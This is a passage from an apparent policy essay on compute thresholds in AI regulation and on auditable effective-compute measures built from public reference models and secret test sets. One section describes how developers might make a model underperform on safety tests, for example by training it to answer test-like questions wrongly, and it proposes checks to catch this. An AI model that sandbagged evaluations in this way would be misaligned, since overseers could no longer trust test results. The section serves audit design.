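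A fixed threshold of effective compute would therefore be a poor fit for the EU's law. Effective compute could still help the Commission rank models from the same year. In the example above, it would show that model C was ahead of model A. But the Commission could also rank models by their benchmark scores, without converting them into compute.

The Commission's guidelines settle many of the questions about what to count. As a general rule, developers should include all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities:

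- If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training text and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100.
- If it builds on the weights of an existing model, it counts the compute that went into those weights.
- It doesn't count safety tests, or failed experiments with synthetic data whose results it threw away.
- It doesn't count research that leads to more efficient training techniques.
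- It doesn't count the training of a teacher model used for distillation, or of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

These rules make raw FLOP easier to calculate consistently, but some of them leave out compute that matters. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a student with 5 × 10^24. Even if the student is nearly as good, its FLOP count is half the EU's threshold. Effective compute would reflect the student's ability, but only on the output reading.

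The Act deals with such cases through exceptions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can consider factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced. A company might do this after a failed run that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but produced a model no better than one trained with 8 × 10^24.

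The developer has the burden of proof in that case. It should provide benchmark results, which it can forecast from scaling laws if the model isn't finished. The European Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, data and training techniques. An effective-compute figure relies on similar evidence. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify it again.

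This arrangement seems sensible. Most developers can quickly check their raw FLOP against the threshold, and evidence about efficiency is needed only for unusual models. The weak point is designation, because the Commission has to notice a highly efficient model below the threshold before it can designate it. Above the threshold, the company has to notify the Commission.

The EU takes the same approach with its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds this threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it can do just one kind of task. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy here too, and says it will keep looking for other criteria and may take benchmarks into account. So it hasn't ruled out a measure closer to ability, provided that small companies could use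 it easily.

### Thresholds in American law

American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than that, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but would have covered a model only if that training compute also cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have kept the law from covering smaller companies as chips became cheaper, but it would also have exempted any dangerous model trained for less.

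California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those the developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like the EU's law, it doesn't adjust the operation count for efficiency.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, covers the models that those laws define. Its scope therefore depends on their compute thresholds, unlike that of OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. Once a model is in scope, OpenAI sorts it into tiers by capability. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the highest tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this arrangement, in which compute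 determines which models are covered and capabilities determine how they are classified.

### Testing for dangerous abilities instead

A law meant to control dangerous abilities could use tests of those abilities as its trigger instead of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons not to rely on such tests alone. Developers can reliably test a model only after they have built it. Different evaluators use different tests and reach different conclusions, and small changes in the wording of a question can change a score. Showing that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one. Thorough tests are expensive, and a company that knows which benchmark decides its legal status can train the model to get a particular score.

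Effective compute has nearly all of these problems. If the figure comes from benchmarks, it is a capability test score converted into compute using a disputed curve, which is a serious problem for a legal trigger. Before training, raw FLOP is more reliable. After training, a regulator that is going to test the model anyway would learn more from testing whether it can help with a cyberattack than from calculating how much compute an older training recipe would have needed to match it.

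Effective compute is more suitable as a legal trigger partway through a training run, when loss is easier to check than the model's capabilities. A law could require developers to test their models whenever effective compute had risen by a set multiple, as the companies' own policies once did. But a regulator would have to supervise this from inside the company, so the requirement would work better as a duty for developers the law already covers than as a way to decide who is covered.

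Capability tests are most useful as a second stage, or as another way to bring a model under the law when its FLOP count is below the threshold. The tests are slow and imperfect, but that is acceptable in both uses because the great majority of models have already been sorted by FLOP count.

### Regulating developers

Epoch AI suggests that lawmakers could regulate organisations, which would avoid many arguments about what counts as training compute. A law could cover any company whose annual AI research spending or compute use exceeds a threshold. A covered company would have duties for all its advanced models, including distilled ones and those it used only internally.

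Suppose company C used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, but 2 × 10^26 over the year on experiments, synthetic data, reward models and earlier versions. It would fall below a threshold of 10^26 per model but above one of 10^26 per developer per year. To apply the per-developer threshold, the regulator would only have to separate research compute from the compute used to serve customers, without deciding which experiments contributed to which model. It would still have to look at the company's logs.

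Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it is a poor guide to risk. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may have almost no revenue, while a large retailer with high revenue may never train an advanced model. SB 53 excludes the retailer by applying its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. However, the laboratory would also be exempt from those duties, no matter how much compute it used, until its revenue passed the threshold.

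Spending on research compute would be a better condition than revenue because it rises with how seriously a company is trying to build advanced AI, and it would exempt most universities and small firms. It would still not cover a small company that copied a leading model cheaply through distillation, so a regulator would also need the power to designate individual models.

### Adjusting the raw number

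The most practical way to use effective compute in law may be to keep raw FLOP as the trigger and let a regulator change the number. If the aim is to keep covering the same level of ability, the calculation is

new threshold = old threshold ÷ efficiency gain since it was set

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and lowers it as methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The regulator would make the difficult estimate of efficiency gains once, in public, for every company. An error would make the threshold somewhat too high or too low for everyone, but no developer could lower its own compute figure by choosing a convenient baseline.

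The estimate could easily be wrong. If efficiency improved twofold a year, the right threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10^25, and if it improved tenfold, it would be 10^24. An average also fits some companies badly. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover models A and B from the earlier example but miss model C, whose developer has much better methods than the others.

Epoch AI doubts that updates of this kind are enough. Policymakers could lower the threshold from time to time if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, but developers now also get large gains from reasoning training, distillation and synthetic data. Nobody knows precisely how much ability each of these adds per FLOP or how they affect one another. This is a reason to base the adjustment on how finished models perform, since that captures every source of improvement, including those researchers don't understand.

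A regulator could also set the threshold low from the start to leave room for gains after pre-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts these gains at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times as much training compute. Heim suggests a simpler way to allow for them, by basing the threshold on what existing models can do with all their improvements.

Each cut to the threshold would also cover more models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP by 2017, and more than 200 had by the time the article appeared. Some of the newly covered developers would be universities and start-ups. Heim treats the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. The threshold could fall more slowly, or even rise, if society became better at coping with models of a given ability.

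Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one-tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would suit a law aimed at the most advanced models, and nobody would have to estimate algorithmic progress. But if the largest runs grew fivefold in a year, so would the threshold, and models that the law had covered the year before would fall below it even though they were just as dangerous.

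The regulator has to update the threshold in time, whether it is raising or lowering it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that slow updates have made legal definitions of other new technologies useless or even harmful. Congress could let an agency change the threshold immediately and take public comments afterwards. It could also require reviews at fixed intervals, since American agencies are more likely to carry out reviews when the law sets a clear schedule. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should be reviewed at least every couple of months. That is reasonable for an internal check, but changing the threshold that often would remove the main advantage of raw FLOP, because a company might start a run below the threshold and finish above it. A yearly change that applied only to runs that hadn't started would let companies plan, and the regulator could use its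 power to designate individual models to cover dangerous ones that appeared between changes.

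## Public reference models and test sets for an auditable measure

Effective compute would be auditable if two organisations could measure the same model separately and get the same result. They can't do this while each developer uses its own private curve and test data. Auditors could instead use their own reference models, trained with a public recipe, and test questions that no developer has seen.

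Heim and Koessler came close to proposing this when they called for standard ways to measure effective compute, perhaps with "a nominal basket of benchmarks", but they left the design to later research. Nobody seems to have published a complete design since. A workable one would probably need five parts:

1. An open reference recipe, with an architecture, training data and method that anyone can copy.
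2. Reference models trained with that recipe at several sizes.
3. A public curve fitted to those models, with error bars.
4. Secret test sets, held by a body that doesn't build or sell AI models.
5. Rules on how to prompt and equip the model, and how much computation it may use per answer.

The developer would only have to give the auditor access to its model and could keep its recipe and curve private. Most of the five parts already exist in some form.

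### Existing reference models

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, set three requirements for a suite of models for scientific research. The models and data must be public, researchers must know exactly what each model had seen at each point in training, and the design must stay consistent across sizes. They found no suite that met all three, so they trained their own. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on two versions of the same text, with 154 checkpoints saved for each model during training.

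Pythia shows that one recipe can work across a wide range of sizes, but it would make a poor reference curve. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. The small models therefore used far more compute than their performance required. The training text, a collection called the Pile, has also gone offline because of copyright problems, so a new suite would need text that its owners can keep distributing.

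Auditors can't save money by combining models from different families into one scale. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models change during training, uses OLMo 2 to check its findings from Pythia, but doesn't treat it as another point on Pythia's scale, because the two differ in architecture, data and training method.

Delphi, a family of models from Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is the closest thing to a finished reference suite. For an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, the team started with a solid recipe and changed it during training when necessary, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). A reference recipe has to stay fixed, although adjusting one during training is a sensible way to build a good model. Delphi's recipe sets the model's size and training settings for any compute budget, and the suite runs from 3 × 10^18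 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the team predicted the largest model's loss from the smaller models and registered the forecast in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the large run and was accurate to within 0.2%.

That is accurate enough to be useful. A 0.2% error in the loss would change effective compute by about 9%, given the total loss of 2.10, reducible loss of 0.50 and slope of 0.097 from the earlier worked example. Delphi's main limitations as a reference suite are that its text is mostly English and its models have had no post-training.

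Other projects show how to measure the effects of data and chance. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) describes 255 open models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, 85 on each of three datasets. An auditor with a suite like this could calculate effective compute against three baselines and report the spread. *DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 datasets and repeats training with three random seeds, which shows how much results vary by chance. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted about 80% of comparisons at one billion parameters, so about one in five was wrong even though the larger models were less than seven times the size.

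### Fitting the curve

A tempting shortcut is to train every reference model on the same number of tokens per parameter, such as 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes the fit unstable. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the reducible loss is A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If D is always 20N and the two exponents are nearly equal, this becomes roughly

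(A + B/20^α) / N^α

The data then determine only the sum in brackets, and many pairs of A and B fit equally well. A reference suite should therefore include some models trained on an unusually small or large amount of text for their size.

*Skaling* (2026) finds that the formula itself misestimates loss at the edges of the tested range because it treats model size and data as independent. Adding one parameter that links them made extrapolation errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller. The new formula can also be fitted using only small models trained on varying amounts of text and models of various sizes trained on a small amount. Fitted this way, it predicted about as well as the old formula fitted to every run, with up to ten times less compute.

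*Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) finds that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when extrapolating to larger amounts of compute, partly because they assume that the scaling formula is correct. An auditor could instead fit the curve without the largest reference models and then measure its error in predicting them.

Curves for individual tasks are less reliable than curves for loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that as models grow, performance stops improving on some tasks and gets worse on others. Across 66 tasks, the usual S-shaped curves were wrong by an average of 3.56 percentage points. The paper's neural network, trained on public models, reduced the average error to 1.99 points. For a score of about 50% on a benchmark that responds to compute as MMLU-Pro does, those errors would change effective compute by factors of about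 1.5 and 1.3, respectively.

The network is more accurate, but a developer that disputed its result would find it hard to trace. It may be better to pool several tests with a simpler statistical model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for 12 benchmarks by estimating a few underlying skills, and gives a range for each prediction.

### An audit step by step

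Suppose a public suite has reference models of up to 10^25 FLOP, and a developer wants to know whether its new model has reached a fourfold trigger. The auditor could proceed like this:

1. The developer gives the auditor the pre-trained model, in a form that shows the probability it assigns to each token.
2. The auditor runs the model on secret text from several areas and measures its loss in each.
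3. It uses the public curve for each area to convert the loss into effective compute.
4. It compares these figures with those of the last model to go through full testing.
5. It widens the result to allow for error, then publishes the range and whether the model needs full testing.

In the second step, the auditor can't compare losses per token, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.10, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.50. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 500 instead of 525. The usual solution is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes and express it in bits, which gives 0.76 bits per byte for the first model and 0.72 for the second.

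The results might look like this, assuming a slope of 0.097 in every area:

| Area | Fall in reducible loss | Last tested model (FLOP) | New model (FLOP) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 10.7% | 2.0 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.2× |
| Science | 12.6% | 2.2 × 10^26 | 8.8 × 10^26 | 4.0× |
| Code | 16.0% | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 6.0× |

If the true slope could be 10% higher or lower, the range widens from 3.2–6.0 to 2.9–7.3. The top of the range is above four, so the developer has to run the full tests.

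A second auditor could repeat the measurement with its own secret text and the same public curve. If the two ranges didn't overlap, either one auditor had made a mistake or the texts tested different things. With a public curve, unlike a developer's private one, both auditors could also check their methods on a reference model left out of the curve, because they would know exactly how much compute that model had used.

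### Testing the finished model

Loss on secret text covers only pre-training. To include reasoning training and tools, the auditor would need a second curve based on post-trained reference models. These could follow the recipe in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which was released with the data, code and intermediate models for every stage of training, including fine-tuning on worked examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. But Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. These differ roughly fourfold in compute, and two points so close together can't show whether the curve is straight.

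The auditor would also have to fix how much compute each model may use per answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that the trade-off between training compute and answering compute could help build a measure of effective compute. In principle, an auditor could use that trade-off to convert extra compute per answer into extra training compute. Giving every model the same budget would be simpler, since the conversion rate is still so uncertain.

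A budget in FLOP would be fairer than one in tokens, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a budget of 10^16 FLOP allows 50,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and 250,000 from one that uses 20 billion. The developer would have to tell the auditor, in confidence, how many parameters the model uses for each token. Testing each model at a small and a large budget would show whether the result depended on the size of the budget.

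The rules for prompts and tools should set a minimum, not a maximum. Every model would get the same basic tools and some fine-tuning on practice questions, and the developer could add anything that improved the score. An auditor that allowed only a fixed prompt might measure how well the prompt suited the model rather than the model's capability.

### Beyond the end of the curve

Even the best public suite of reference models would probably end well below the most advanced models, so the auditor would have to extrapolate the curve, and any error in its slope would cause a larger error in the estimate the further the curve was extended.

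We can estimate the cost of a longer curve from Olmo 3. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Ettinger and colleagues used 512 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for 35 days, which cost about $2 million at their price of $2 per chip-hour, or about $1.8 million per 10^24 FLOP. The table applies this price to suites of four models, in which each model uses ten times the compute of the previous one. It also shows how much each suite would overstate the effective compute of a model whose true value is 10^27 FLOP.

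| Largest reference model (FLOP) | Computing cost | Distance to 10^27 | Slope 1.5% too low | Slope 5% too low | Slope 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $0.2 million | 10,000× | 1.15× | 1.6× | 2.8× |
| 10^24 | $2 million | 1,000× | 1.11× | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 10^25 | $20 million | 100× | 1.07× | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 10^26 | $200 million | 10× | 1.04× | 1.1× | 1.3× |

Delphi's forecast was about as accurate as one with a 1.5% error in the slope, so forecasts can be very accurate. But that was one forecast by a team that controlled every detail of the recipe, and an auditor shouldn't count on doing as well every time. The table also assumes that the curve stays straight, and even careful work with the smaller models can't reveal a bend beyond the last reference model.

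Much of this error cancels when the auditor compares two models, as it does with a developer's own curve. If the slope is 10% too low, a true fourfold rise is measured as a 4.7-fold rise, whether the two models are just past the end of the curve or 100 times past it. A public suite is therefore much better suited to a trigger based on how far a model has advanced than to a threshold at a fixed amount of effective compute.

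A suite of reference models that stops at 10^25 FLOP seems the best compromise. It would cost about $20 million in computing, not counting staff, repeated runs or failures. That is a lot for a university, but the largest developers spend much more on a single model. Extending the suite to 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much for a fairly small gain in accuracy. Anyone who trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would also normally take on the EU's duties for models with systemic risk.

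### Keeping the tests secret

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are obvious candidates to hold the test sets. Anthropic trusted the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, with an unfinished version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute could write its own questions and use the same public curve. Then a leak from one wouldn't spoil the other's tests, and developers wouldn't have to rely on a single government.

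The test questions are most likely to leak during the audit itself. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question. The auditor could run the model on its own isolated machines, but then the auditor would have to protect an extremely valuable model from theft. Alternatively, the auditor could use each question only once.

Using each question only once is expensive because a precise test needs many questions. On a 500-question test with a score of about 50%, chance alone would typically shift estimated effective compute by a factor of 1.3, again assuming that scores respond to compute as they do on MMLU-Pro. With 2,000 questions, the factor falls to 1.14. An auditor that checked ten models a year with 2,000 fresh questions each would need 20,000 questions a year, which would cost $2 million at an assumed $100 per question.

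Secret questions can still leak in other ways, for example if someone posts a similar one online. Reference models help detect this because their training data is public, so anyone can search it for the test questions. Suppose reference models score equally well on an old set of questions and a new one. If a developer's model shows an eightfold rise in effective compute on the old set but only a fourfold rise on the new one, it was probably trained on some of the old questions or very similar ones.

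The auditor also has to replace test sets when they saturate. To keep results comparable across the change, it needs scores from the same models on both the old and the new test. Ho and colleagues link benchmarks this way, fixing the difficulty of one benchmark at zero and placing every other benchmark and model relative to it. But they think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them.

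Reference models could be run on every new test the day it was introduced, although the small ones would often score no better than chance. Marin found this with Delphi models trained using less than about 10^21 FLOP. The probability these models assigned to the right answer still rose smoothly with compute, so the team fitted its curve to those probabilities and then converted them into scores.

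### Developers who train for the tests

Even if the questions stay secret, developers will know roughly what they cover, and that may be enough to raise their models' scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with over 500 models in which choosing training text that resembled a benchmark improved results on it.

This is less of a problem for safety tests, because a developer that trained its model on biology text to do well on a biology test would get a model that knew more biology, and the higher figure would correctly call for more testing. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would instead try to make its model do badly. It could save biology text for fine-tuning, or train the model to give wrong answers to questions that looked like tests.

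The auditor's best defences would be to measure both the pre-trained and the finished model, and to fine-tune the finished model briefly on practice questions. If a little practice raised its score far more than it did for reference models of similar ability, its original score probably understated its ability. Loss on ordinary text is also harder to fake than answers to questions, since a model that predicts text badly is usually worse at everything else. These checks would not reliably stop a determined developer who controls the model's training, but they would make cheating much harder than choosing a convenient baseline.

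The temptation would reverse if companies started advertising their audit results, because they would then want high figures. Training for the tests would make weak models look strong. An auditor could reduce this temptation by publishing only the rise since the last tested model instead of a ranking.

### Replacing an old baseline

A recipe from 2026 will eventually become a poor reference. By 2030, models trained with it may fail nearly every question that separates one frontier model from another. Their training data will also lack recent events, so they will predict new text badly, and a newer model would seem to have more effective compute just because it was trained on more recent news. This problem would be smaller for secret text about mathematics or programming than for journalism.

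*TasteVal* (2026) deals with a similar problem when it compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts. It expresses results in effective compute, meaning the compute a system needs to complete research tasks. A single reference can't tell very weak systems apart, so *TasteVal* compares each system with a reference close to its own level and then links the references in a chain. It calculates the ratio between two neighbouring references using only systems that both can measure, defined as those with a multiplier between 0.05 and 3 against each reference.

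An auditor could do the same with training recipes by introducing a new suite every two or three years and measuring a dozen models against both the old and the new one. If each link is typically off by a factor of 1.2, a chain of four would be off by a factor of about 1.4, which is acceptable for tracking progress over a decade. The ratio between two recipes can also change with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with LSTMs and transformers, so the auditor should measure each link with models as close as possible to the current frontier.

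### Whether a capability test would be enough

If an auditor already has a secret test of an ability such as hacking, it could set a pass mark and skip the conversion into compute. This seems better for deciding whether a finished model is dangerous, as it does for a regulator.

An auditor wanting a common scale could also use an index like the one Ho and colleagues built. Their code is public and takes seconds to run, and they didn't have to train any models. Based on the average relationship they found between capability and compute, a fourfold rise in effective compute corresponds to about 0.23 points on their index, so a policy could require testing after every 0.23-point gain without mentioning compute. The index would first need better data, since many of its scores come from outside sources that tested models in different ways. It would also need to be precise, because the ten most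 capable models in their data were within about 0.2 points of one another, which is less than one fourfold step.

The main added benefits of converting into compute are that a developer can forecast from its planned compute when the next tests will be due, and can easily check its progress during training by measuring loss.

Reference models would be useful even to an auditor that reported only test scores. The auditor would know exactly how they were trained, and their abilities would never change, so unexpectedly high scores on a new test set would mean the questions were too easy. The auditor could then correct the test set before using it on anyone's latest model. This may be the best reason to build the suite, since it doesn't depend on extrapolating a curve 100 times beyond its last point.
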